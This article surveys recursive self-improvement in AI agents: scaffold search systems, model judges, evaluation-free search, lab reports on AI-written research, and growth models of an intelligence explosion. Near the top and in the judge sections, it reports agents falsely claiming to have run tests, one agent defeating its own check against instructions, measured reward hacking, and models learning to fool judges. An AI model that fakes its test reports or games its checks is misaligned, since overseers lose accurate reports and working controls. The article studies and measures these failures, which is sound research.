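Sakana AI reports that some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine claimed to have run tests that they had never run, and later treated those claims as evidence that their code worked. The researchers created a score for this fault and asked the system to fix it. In many cases it proposed real solutions, but one agent got a perfect score by defeating the check, despite explicit instructions not to interfere with it.

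The researchers caught this because the archive records every change. They say that this case was easy to detect and that preventing such behaviour will take more work. Reading the changes is practical for a run of 80 agents, but much less so for a run of thousands. Keeping the evaluator out of the agent's reach, as AlphaEvolve does, blocks direct interference, but it doesn't stop a program from exploiting something the evaluator fails to measure.

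Srikanth and colleagues measured this second kind of hacking in AIDE². They had its agents speed up kernels for graphics processors, a type of task that the search had not used. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then used the kernels to train three neural networks and measured how much of the speedup remained.

| Agent | Rate of reward hacking | Approximate cases out of 38 |
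|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 55% | 21 |
| Evolved agent, step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Evolved agent, step 85 | 32% | 12 |
| Human-engineered agent | 39% | 15 |

The drop from 55% to 32% is larger than chance would usually produce. The final agent beat the human-engineered one by only about three cases, which could easily be luck.

The search in AIDE² did not explicitly aim to reduce reward hacking, but its use of private scores may have helped to do so. A research agent receives one score while it works, and the outer loop keeps or rejects the agent based on its score on private data. Suppose one agent raises its visible score from 70 to 90 by exploiting a quirk of the test, while its private score stays at 70. Another reaches 80 on both. A search that used visible scores would keep the first agent, but AIDE² would keep the second. Over many rounds, this could favour agents that also hack less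 on new kinds of tasks.

This explanation is plausible but unproven. Srikanth and colleagues say that their results don't identify which rewrites caused the drop. One possible cause is that whenever the step-85 agent asks the model for code, it adds an instruction telling the model that the solution will be scored on a private test and that robust approaches are better. If this was the cause, a person could have added the same instruction without any search. A second run that selected agents by their visible scores would directly test whether hiding the scores matters.

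Hiding scores also has limits, because the agent that proposes the rewrites sees the private grades. After 99 proposals, a rewrite can again win by luck.

The agent and evaluator weren't fully separated either. The private scoring script for one task crashed on every test case if a single case failed, and the step-85 agent contains a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the system repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. That is reassuring about this agent, but an agent that can repair its own scoring may also be able to corrupt it.

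### When a language model is the judge

A computer can measure how fast a kernel runs, but it has no comparable test for whether an explanation is clear or a research idea is promising. Many systems use a language model to judge these instead. Of the 90 studies that Chen and colleagues coded, 34 rely at least partly on the system's own judgment or a learned judge to guide the search. In 14 studies, the system can change its own evaluator, and eight of these report no fixed outside reference for the changes.

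*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows that training a model on its own judgments can raise its scores without making it more accurate. A small model, Qwen3-4B, answered grade-school math problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and trained on its preferences. Zhou used the solutions only to check the results. After two rounds, the judge approved 94% of the answers, up from 72%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control experiment that rewarded correct answers instead, the judge's approval rate did not rise.

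The setup made a large failure possible. Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning to keep its accuracy low. If accuracy is $a$ and the judge approves correct answers at rate $T$ and wrong ones at rate $F$, the judge overstates accuracy by

$$aT + (1-a)F - a \;\le\; 1-a.$$

At 20% accuracy, the gap can reach 80 points, and here it reached 74. When the model could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was about 9 points. A model judge is therefore most dangerous on problems the model usually gets wrong, where improvement would also be most useful.

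Adding other judges helped little. A panel of three models from different families still approved 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree. Training the model against the panel raised the panel's approval of wrong answers from 41% to 73%, because the model learned to write mistakes that all three judges approved.

In evolutionary search with a frozen model, selecting programs by the judge's preferences can have the same effect as training on them. In another experiment, Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, then had the same model choose the best one for each problem. The judge approved about 88% of the chosen programs, but only 29% passed the hidden tests. Single programs had passed 27% of the time, so choosing from 16 raised the pass rate by only about two percentage points.

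New tasks won't necessarily expose the problem. Chen and colleagues show that if a second grader shares a fraction $\lambda$ of the first judge's bias $b$, and its other errors average out, it overstates the true gain by

$$\lambda\,(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{initial}}).$$

If a search inflates the judge's scores by 20 points and a second grader shares half of the judge's bias, the second grader will report 10 points of improvement that don't exist, even on tasks nobody has used before. Measuring the shared fraction, $\lambda$, requires a trusted reference, such as executable tests or a fixed set of expert labels.

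Zhou found that, in some cases, a judge approves far fewer wrong answers if it has to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's. The judge approved 72% of wrong answers when it was only instructed to recompute the answer, but 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. In a further training experiment, the judge solved each problem without seeing the candidate's answer and approved none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented false improvement, but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

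The method also requires a judge that can solve the problem itself. In the math experiment, the judge working independently did so 93% of the time. On the coding problems, having the judge commit to its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 points to 23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge, but increased it from 59 to 64 for the smallest judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The method is therefore useful for checking a weaker model's work, but not for judging an idea beyond the judge's own ability. The answers must also be easy to compare.

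### Using past human decisions

The paper-review task in *Hyperagents* scores agents on how well they predict conference decisions already made by people, so it doesn't need a model judge. A program can check these predictions, although it can't directly measure a paper's quality. The gains carried over to held-out test tasks, so the agents had not merely learned the cases that guided the search.

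Checking against past decisions also reveals when a system becomes too lenient. When one change made an agent accept 94% of papers, as described earlier, its accuracy fell. The judge in the self-play experiment also became more lenient, but that loop counted its growing approval as success.

However, an agent scored on past decisions learns to predict what reviewers accept, including their mistakes and preferences, and this may differ from recognizing good research. The agent is marked wrong for recognizing the value of an original paper that reviewers wrongly rejected. *Hyperagents* also lists its fixed evaluation protocols among the limits of its results. Scoring this way requires many past decisions of the same kind, and there may be very few for a question like whether a new line of research deserves a year of work.

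A system could also replace its graders over time and check each new one against human decisions. Chen and colleagues' Red Queen Gödel Machine does this by testing replacement graders against fixed labels. Using the same labels makes the graders comparable with each other, but it doesn't guarantee that they will grade unfamiliar work correctly.

### Improving agents without evaluating them

In November 2026, a team that includes Schmidhuber went further and removed task scores from the search. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, introduce ELITE, which decides what to keep by reading code. In each generation, it does the following:

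1. It examines the current agent's code and proposes seven improvements.
2. It implements each one separately, starting from the same agent.
3. It runs automatic checks and discards versions that, for example, don't run or lack a required interface.
4. It reads the remaining versions, looks for changes that work well together, and builds a new agent that combines them.
5. It keeps the new agent if it passes a stricter set of checks, including a test of the main workflow.

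The system never receives information about how many programming tasks a new agent can solve. In the comparison below, every method started from the same agent and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and scores are averaged over three runs. The two rival systems used the 60 SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches.

| | Initial agent | Darwin Gödel Machine | Huxley-Gödel Machine | ELITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
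| SWE-bench Pro, 60 tasks | 60.0% | 86.7% | 88.3% | 85.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.0% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| Polyglot | 64.0% | 62.7% | 64.7% | 69.3% |
| Task evaluations during the search | none | 810 | 800 | 0 |
| Estimated cost of the search | none | $45 | $30 | $8 |

ELITE trails on SWE-bench Pro by fewer than two tasks out of 60. The Huxley-Gödel Machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine have an advantage there because they selected agents on the same tasks, so their scores may include some luck. ELITE outscored both on the two benchmarks that none of the searches used, where the Huxley-Gödel Machine barely improved on the initial agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine scored slightly below it.

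One of the variants that Ren and colleagues tested shows a similar trade-off. It still wrote seven separate versions but kept the one that scored best on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks. This raised the Pro score to 91.7%, but the Polyglot score was 62.0%, slightly below where it started. Another variant, in which a language model compared the versions in pairs and kept the winner, reached 85.0% on Pro but only 46.0% on Polyglot. Ren and colleagues ran each variant only once, so these differences are suggestive at best.

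ELITE doesn't use task scores, but it still depends on automatic testing. Without the checks that an agent runs properly, its average over the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the initial agent's 62.7%. Checking whether a program works at all takes little compute, gives a result that is hard to dispute, and prevents the worst mistakes.

The starting agent also had faults that were easy to fix. In the first successful generation of one run, six of the seven separate versions scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, and the seventh scored 3.3%. The combined agent scored 81.7%. When almost every sensible change helps by about 20 points, the system doesn't need a precise score to choose between changes. The later generations together added only 5 points.

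A harder test used Claude Opus 5.5 and started from mini-swe-agent. Over ten rounds, the score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified, and by 6 points on Polyglot. This is better evidence that reading code can guide useful changes, because the search began from an established agent with a higher initial score.

ELITE's success is consistent with the argument that a closed loop adds no information. A language model already encodes a lot of knowledge about how to build software, and ELITE turns some of it into a better scaffold. This can produce large gains until the model can no longer generate good ideas or distinguish them from bad ones. Ren and colleagues leave longer runs for future work. In the run they analysed most closely, two of the five accepted updates lowered the agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, and ELITE kept both because nothing in the loop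 could detect the loss.

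## Can the loop improve the underlying model?

Most of the searches described so far did not change the model's weights. A better scaffold can bring out more of a model's abilities, but the same model still writes every proposal, and in a system like ELITE it also judges them. Zhang and colleagues describe how an agent could in principle get past this limit by rewriting its own training script to produce a new model. They left this for later work because of the cost and added complexity.

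Whether the extra expense is worthwhile depends on how much a better model adds compared with a better scaffold.

### Separating the scaffold's gain from the model's

The Darwin Gödel Machine's transfer tests allow this comparison by running the initial and evolved scaffolds with two successive Claude models on 200 SWE-bench tasks.

| | Initial scaffold | Evolved scaffold | Gain from the scaffold |
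|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0% | 50.0% | 30.0 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% | 40.5 points |
| Gain from the newer model | −1.0 points | 9.5 points | |

Upgrading both raised the score by 39.5 points. The credit due to each depends on which upgrade comes first, so a fair method is to average over the two orders. The scaffold's share is then

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(50.0 - 20.0) + (59.5 - 19.0)\big] = 35.25 \text{ points},$$

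and the newer model gets the other 4.25. The scaffold accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement.

The same calculation gives a different split on Polyglot. Replacing o3-mini with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the initial scaffold with the one evolved on Polyglot raised the score from 14.2% to 33.3%. The calculation attributes 8.9 of those 19.1 points to the scaffold and 10.2 to the model. The two Claude models were closely related and limited by the same clumsy file editor, whereas o3-mini was much worse than Claude at these exercises. The split between scaffold and model therefore varies, depending on which of them is limiting the system.

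Scaffold search can beat extended manual work when the scaffold is the weak part. On Polyglot, the evolved agent did far better than Aider, a coding agent whose developers had tested it against that benchmark for over a year.

But newer models can make such a lead obsolete. A year later, the Mendel Gödel Machine's initial agent ran on a fairly small model and, before any evolution, scored about 9 points higher than the Darwin Gödel Machine's best result in the table. The samples and initial scaffolds differ, so the comparison is rough. Scaffolds still mattered, since the one the Mendel Gödel Machine evolved also gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro a large gain.

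Stronger models may also need less search to get a good scaffold. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own scaffold, mostly its tools, while working on a software issue. If a model can write the tool it needs during a task, there is less reason to spend two weeks searching for that tool beforehand.

### How SWE-bench lost its value as a measure

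Comparisons across years also rely on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI published in 2024 and that has become less reliable since then. Zhang and colleagues warned that foundation models' training data probably included SWE-bench.

In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of SWE-bench Verified and said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The audit found that some of the problems had been in leading models' training data, and that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions (The Decoder, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*; Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, September 2026). Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

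The faulty tests mainly affect the highest scores. They cover at least 82 of the 500 problems, so an agent that solved all the rest but none of these would score about 84%. Gains above that may come from guessing or remembering the faulty tests' expected answers instead of from better programming.

Leaked problems distort comparisons between models more than comparisons between scaffolds. A newer model may score higher because more of the answers were in its training data, but when one model runs in two scaffolds, its training data is the same in both. The rise from 19.0% to 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is therefore reasonable evidence that the evolved scaffold helps, though better tools could also help a model use a memorized solution. Polyglot is a partial check, because Zhang and colleagues considered it less likely to be in the training data. The scaffold evolved on SWE-bench still doubled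 o3-mini's score there.

### Evolving optimizers and training code

If the model is what limits a system, the search has to change the process that produces models. It can change the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers to reduce its errors), the layout of the network, or the order and length of training. All of these are code, and an evaluator can score a change by training a model with it and measuring the result.

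*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) applied this to optimizers that contain a neural network. Its system, HADA, works on black-box optimization, in which a program searches for the inputs that give the lowest output of a function without knowing the function's formula. A conventional optimizer follows fixed rules for choosing which inputs to try next. In the kind that HADA evolves, a neural network adjusts the optimizer as it runs, based on its progress. Experts normally design both the optimizer and the network by hand for each type of problem.

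HADA stores each design as a Python project with its network, optimizer, training code and tests. One step of the search works as follows:

1. The search picks an earlier project, favouring high scores and projects with few descendants, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.
2. A "hyper agent" reads the project's code, logs and scores. It then edits the instructions of a second agent, the task agent, and can also edit its own.
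3. The task agent follows its new instructions and changes the project.
4. The system trains the new network for five epochs (passes through the training problems), tests it in five runs and stores the result.

The score compares the improvement an optimizer achieves with the largest possible one. If $f^0$ is the starting value, $f^T$ the best value found and $f^*$ the true minimum, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{f^0 - f^T}{f^0 - f^*}.$$

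An optimizer that starts at 100 and reaches 10 when the minimum is 0 scores 0.9. This scale lets HADA compare designs across functions with very different values.

The search ran for 100 steps from a deliberately naive design, and both agents used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The best design then trained for 20 epochs. The main test set contained 24 functions of 20 variables, and each optimizer could evaluate a function 10,000 times. Yu and colleagues report "performance leap" figures of 121.7% over the best existing methods for single-objective problems, 114.7% for constrained problems and 104.3% for multi-objective problems.

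The first figure, 121.7%, is hard to read as an increase. The single-objective score can't exceed 1, so the best existing method would have to have scored about 0.45 or less. If the figures are percentages of the older methods' scores, the gains are about 22%, 15% and 4%, which would still be useful.

HADA is a full evolutionary search, with an archive, parents and an improver that can rewrite itself. It trains a new neural network at every step, but that network only steers an optimizer. HADA's discoveries don't change DeepSeek-V4-Pro or make it better at programming. Training a language model is also a different kind of problem, because it involves adjusting billions of weights instead of 20 variables and has gradients that show how each weight affects the error. Yu and colleagues also count the testing procedure among the project's editable files, which leaves more room for reward hacking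 than AlphaEvolve's separate evaluator does.

### Why small training runs can stand in for large ones

A search can't train a large language model from scratch for every idea, so it needs tests that take less compute. HADA uses five epochs of training as a proxy for 20, and language model researchers usually train small models first.

How useful this is depends on how well the cheap test predicts the expensive one. Suppose the true value of the candidates follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the results of the small test have a correlation of $\rho$ with the true value. If $E_N$ is the average maximum of $N$ standard normal draws, picking the best of $N$ candidates on the small test gains on average

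$$\rho \, \sigma \, E_N.$$

If small-test results have a correlation of 0.5 with full-size results, using them to pick the best of 100 candidates gains $0.5 \times 2.51\sigma$, or $1.25\sigma$. Testing five candidates at full size gains $1.16\sigma$, so the small tests are better if each takes less than a twentieth of the compute of a full one. But with a correlation of 0.2, 100 small tests gain only $0.50\sigma$, less than the $0.56\sigma$ from testing two candidates at full size.

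Karpathy's autoresearch is the best-known example of this approach. About 3% of its 700 experiments produced an improvement, and each improvement made training about half a percent faster on average. The changes also helped a somewhat larger model on which the agent had not tested them, which is encouraging, but this is a much easier test than moving to a model a thousand times the size.

Autoresearch is also a very simple search, in which one agent makes successive changes to one file, whereas the nanoGPT experiment in *Continually self-improving AI* used evolutionary search. Neither improved the model that proposed the changes. For that to happen, a developer would have to train the next large model with the new recipe and then use that model to run the search. AlphaEvolve came closer by cutting the training time of Gemini, the model family it uses, by 1%.

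Some companies also hope to improve the hardware. Business Standard reports that Ricursive Intelligence, a startup led by the people behind Google DeepMind's chip-design system AlphaChip, wants to use AI to cut chip design time from one or two years to days. It plans to later train better models on those chips. These are plans rather than results. Ricursive is a separate company from Socher's Recursive.

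### Training a model on data it makes itself

A model can also change its own weights by producing new training examples, without any change to the training code. The most successful case is AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, which started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Demis Hassabis, who led Google DeepMind at the time, recalled at Davos in January 2026 that AlphaZero played chess like a master after one morning of training and was as strong as a world champion that same evening.

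AlphaZero repeatedly updated a neural network using games the network had played, rather than evolving code. This worked because the rules of chess determine who won, so every game came with a correct label. Hassabis sees two obstacles to doing the same in the real world, according to Business Standard. A system needs a reliable model of how the world responds to its actions and a way to verify that a new idea is an improvement. Mathematics and programming mostly meet the second condition because a proof or program can be checked.

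The effect of checking is easy to calculate. Suppose a model solves a fraction $p$ of its practice problems, and a filter keeps correct solutions at rate $T$ and wrong ones at rate $F$. The fraction of the new training data that is correct is

$$\frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}.$$

Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and trains on those of its answers that pass a filter. If the filter is a set of tests that passes every correct program and 2% of wrong ones, 93% of the training data is correct. If it is a judge that approves every correct answer but also lets through 72% of wrong ones, as one of Zhou's judges did, only 26% of the data is correct, and the model trains mostly on its own mistakes.

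The experiments described earlier fit this pattern. Zhou's four-billion-parameter model did not become more accurate by training on its own judgments, and R-Zero's early gains didn't last. MetaRSI, which trains its model on successful attempts, did improve on separate test data. It is also the clearest example of scaffold search contributing to the model's training, because a better scaffold produces those attempts.

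Developers of the largest models already train them on data the models generate. In GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, says that an important part of Gemini's training consists of the model generating data and exploring possible solutions to find strategies missing from human data. He adds that Google will keep using human data because it keeps the models useful in everyday life and teaches them how people want to work. Passing a test suite can show that a program runs, but it is little evidence that anyone would want to use it.

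### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

The published experiments mostly involve small models. The companies that train the largest models have released figures on how much of that work AI now does, but they measured and selected these figures themselves. Most of the work is also not evolutionary search.

Anthropic has published the most. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's systems in May 2026, up from low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025. Business Standard adds that engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and that the typical respondent in a survey of 130 employees estimated a fourfold increase in output. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures probably overstate the gain. They describe ordinary agent work, in which an engineer asks for a change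 and decides whether to accept it.

The company also reports that the speedup its models achieve on a test of optimizing training code has risen from about 3 times to 52 times. As with the kernel problems given to AlphaEvolve, a computer can measure the result exactly. But the test code must have been far from optimal for a 52-times speedup to be possible. Engineers have already optimized the code that trains large models, so the same skill would save much less time there.

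Anthropic's broadest measure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which it put at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. In the September post introducing the measure, Anthropic says that people still supervise this work and that its own models made the ratings. The ratings are subject to the weaknesses of any model judge, though these alone are unlikely to explain such a large rise in six months. The measure also combines many kinds of work, so it doesn't show how much Claude contributes to choosing what to study.

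One Anthropic project comes closer to a search. The company gave agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers made modest progress in about a week, which is around 80 hours of combined work if both worked full time. The agents came close to solving the problem in over 800 hours of combined work, roughly ten times as long. People set the problem and defined what counted as a good answer, much as AlphaEvolve's users do. But the agents designed the experiments themselves, whereas an evolutionary search uses a fixed rule to decide which candidate to change next.

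OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition describes delegated research, which doesn't require an archive or selection rule. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

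### Google's agents and their share of the compute

Google's statements are the most relevant to the route Zhang and colleagues proposed, because they describe agents that train models. GoogleWatchBlog reports that in some parts of the research process, agents test hypotheses on their own, build and train test models, and evaluate the results. They also directly control part of the computing power reserved for Gemini, which goes well beyond writing code on request. Google expects this part to grow. However, Kavukcuoglu says that the loop isn't closed and that no automatic process produces the next version of Gemini.

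Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put it more strongly a month earlier. In Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, he describes self-improvement loops that run alongside researchers in various parts of model development, but says "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI" (recursive self-improvement).

In a Financial Times interview at the end of November, Kavukcuoglu credited self-improvement with driving the recent leap in Gemini's abilities, as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. He also said that Google would keep human oversight because of the risk of losing control. unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026) notes that the interview gave neither the size of the effect nor the full training process. It adds that Google DeepMind's official podcast had discussed the technique on 19 November.

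The interview also contains another explanation for the leap. In Morris's *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, a longer Arabic account, Kavukcuoglu says that his team had identified the necessary investments six or seven months earlier and that these were gradually producing results. Both explanations can be true, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed without a comparison that leaves out the agents. Google was also trying to win back customers from OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave it a reason to sound confident.

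Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, the model it announced in September, finds no significant overall acceleration of research, a judgment based on a survey of 12 senior staff. The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) gives the report's main figures. AI writes more than 75% of Google DeepMind's working code, but engineers delegated only 11.9% of code changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April. The other 88% or so still need human edits. Argon solves only about half of the tasks in an internal test, and people still play the main role in choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training has gone wrong.

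Researchers still seem to value the agents' work. Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on recursive self-improvement, wrote that the team that handles the later stages of training had begun to ask for a quota of Argon use instead of raw chips. A team would make that trade only if it expected the model to get more out of the computing power than the team could by using the chips directly.

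Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI doubts that this trend will extend to the most important decisions. According to Business Standard, citing IEEE Spectrum, he argues that managing the growing complexity of large models is hard to automate, and that no organization will hand an AI system the billions of dollars needed to train a top model. Google's agents are a partial counterexample, since they already control some of the budget. But a company could reasonably trust agents with test models long before full-scale runs, because a failed test wastes little compute, while a failed full-scale run could waste months of work.

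### Two research projects that the original authors rejected

The laboratories' figures measure how much work agents do. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), examined the quality of the research agents produce. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the model couldn't have learned the answers during training. The researchers who wrote those papers then judged the agents' results.

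The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome, so the failure wasn't specific to Claude.

This result is compatible with the laboratories' own accounts. Anthropic and Google DeepMind report that AI writes most of their code, and the agents in this experiment had no trouble with the code. They failed at open-ended research, where they had no score to measure their progress. Karpathy's agent did have one, because it could train a model after each change and compare its error with the previous model's.

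Two papers are a very small sample, and the original authors are not neutral judges, since they had already chosen their own way to answer the question. But they were also the people best able to recognize a weak answer. Later models such as Claude Opus 5.5 might do better on the same questions, and repeating the experiment with them would test research ability more directly than counting merged code again.

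## Do the gains compound?

If AI agents do more of the work of building the next model, that model will probably arrive sooner. Whether later models arrive even sooner depends on how the gains change from one round to the next.

### From halving gains to explosive growth

Suppose the first round of self-improvement raises a score by 10 points, and each later round gains half as much as the one before. After $n$ rounds, the total gain is

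$$10 + 5 + 2.5 + \dots + \frac{10}{2^{n-1}} = 20\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^n}\right).$$

Suppose the first round gains 10 points and each later round gains half as much as the one before. However long the loop runs, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. If each round gained 90% as much as the last, the limit would be 100 points. If each gained 10% more than the last, there would be no limit, and the 25th round would gain about ten times as much as the first. A loop can therefore improve in every round and still level off. The ELITE run described earlier looks like this, since most of its gain came in the first successful generation.

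Economists describe research that goes on continuously with a growth equation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{\varphi} R^{\lambda}.$$

Here $A$ is the level of the technology, $R$ is research effort and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\varphi$ describes how past progress affects new progress. It is negative if each advance makes the next one harder to find, and positive if earlier advances help. The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With $\lambda = 0.5$, ten times the effort makes progress only 3.2 times as fast.

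When people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as organizations can hire. With self-improvement, better AI also means more research effort. If $R$ grows in proportion to $A$, so that $R = cA$, then

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta c^{\lambda} A^{\varphi + \lambda - 1}.$$

The growth rate, on the left side, keeps rising as $A$ rises only if $\varphi + \lambda$ exceeds 1. If the sum is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, the technology still improves without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

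The table shows one case on each side. Both start at $A = 1$ with a growth rate of 100% a year, and both have $\lambda = 0.9$.

| | $\varphi = -0.4$, sum 0.5 | $\varphi = 0.6$, sum 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | $A = (1 + t/2)^2$ | $A = 1/(1 - t/2)^2$ |
| First doubling takes | 0.83 years | 0.59 years |
| Second doubling takes | 1.17 years | 0.41 years |
| Third doubling takes | 1.66 years | 0.29 years |
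| Level after 1 year | 2.25 | 4 |
| Level after 1.9 years | 3.8 | 400 |
| Level as $t$ approaches 2 years | 4 | infinite |

In the right-hand column, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into two years. No real system can double infinitely many times, so the equation must stop holding before then.

### Limits on compute and time

AI research needs chips as well as ideas, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that sceptics of an intelligence explosion often focus on hardware. Suppose research effort grows with $A$ until the available compute can't support any more experiments. From then on, $R$ is constant, and whether doublings get faster or slower depends only on $\varphi$. In the fast case above, where $\varphi$ is 0.6, progress would speed up at first, but once it reached the compute limit, each doubling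 of $A$ would take about a third longer than the last.

This limit could matter soon, because experiments already use most of the research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. Nobody has established how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute, and the one attempt the paper cites was inconclusive.

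More money can raise the limit. If better models bring in more revenue, a company can buy more chips and train still better models. But data centres take time to build, and local opposition can stop them. Cunningham and colleagues report that such opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

Experiments also take time. In the right-hand column of the table, the 20th doubling would take about seven hours, which is too short to train a large model. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time each loop takes rapidly approaches zero. Growth can still be faster than exponential even if that time stays constant. For example, if four successive generations multiply a system's capability by two, three, four and five, the total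 gain is 120-fold, but if the pattern continues, capability is still finite at every date.

### What the AIDE² curve can show

In its main run, AIDE² accepted five rewrites in the first 49 proposals (steps 2, 6, 28, 39 and 47) and two in the last 50 (steps 63 and 85). This spacing alone doesn't show that the loop was running out of improvements, because new records become rarer in any long series. If all 99 proposals had been equally good, the expected number accepted by luck would be 4.2, as calculated earlier, with 3.5 in the first 49 and 0.7 in the last 50. AIDE² had more than that in both halves, though the comparison is rough because its proposals built on the best agent so far.

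The spacing of the gains doesn't show acceleration either, because it doesn't show how large each gain is. Even the sizes can mislead when a score has a maximum. An agent that goes from 50% to 75% and then to 87.5% gains half as many points the second time, but it halves its failures both times. Whether that is a slowdown depends on which measure matters more.

A bigger problem is that the improver never changed during the main run. In the growth equation, $A$ rose while $R$ stayed fixed, so the curve can't show whether better agents make better improvers. Srikanth and colleagues tried to answer that question with the ignition test, but the result was inconclusive.

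Detecting a trend also requires more than two improvers. In the MetaRSI swap test, the gain rose from 4.9 points with the first improver to 7.2 with the second. For the gains to compound, a third improver would have to add more than 9.5 points to the same starting system.

Improvements can arrive faster even as each one takes more work. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) therefore tests for recursive self-improvement by whether each system, in turn, helps produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work. A company that doubles its output by running four times as many agents makes faster progress but fails this test. Research in ordinary industries has tended to become less productive. The paper cites a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that research effort rose in a range of industries while progress per unit of effort fell.

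### Easy improvements first

Agents seem to run into diminishing returns faster than people do. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick the low-hanging apples.

METR, a research organization that assesses risks from advanced AI, tested this by having an agent speed up the training of nanoGPT. Contributors' estimates suggested that each 1% increase in training speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agent's first improvements cost much less, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that spending more on running agents currently does little to strengthen the self-improvement loop. However, the agent's results come from a single run. Progress could also continue even though each model eventually stalls, if a better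 model can find improvements that the current one can't.

AI may also speed up only part of the work, and the remaining parts then limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law), as happened with AlphaEvolve's kernel. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a period of acceleration that ends unless AI starts to improve the other parts too. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with designing new networks. Nearly all the published searches depend on quick automatic tests, so they are mostly in the areas where AI is expected to help most.

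AI might also get rapidly better at optimizing algorithms but not at most other work. The loop could then accelerate for a while without much effect on the rest of the economy.

### How strong is the feedback now?

To estimate the strength of the whole loop, Cunningham and colleagues draw AI development as a network of quantities that affect one another. They multiply the strengths of the links around each loop. Their $A$ is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of a given ability takes half as much compute to train. In the notation used above, progress accelerates without more staff or compute if

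$$\frac{\lambda}{1-\varphi} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The second factor measures how strongly research effort $R$ responds to model capability $C$, and the third measures how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency $A$. If research effort grows in proportion to $A$, the product of these two factors is 1, and the condition is again that $\varphi + \lambda$ exceeds 1.

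They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, and fill in the formula as follows:

- Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the first factor is about 1.
- Multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 ECI points.
- The loop therefore sustains its own acceleration if each extra ECI point makes research at least $1/6.5$, or about 15%, more productive.

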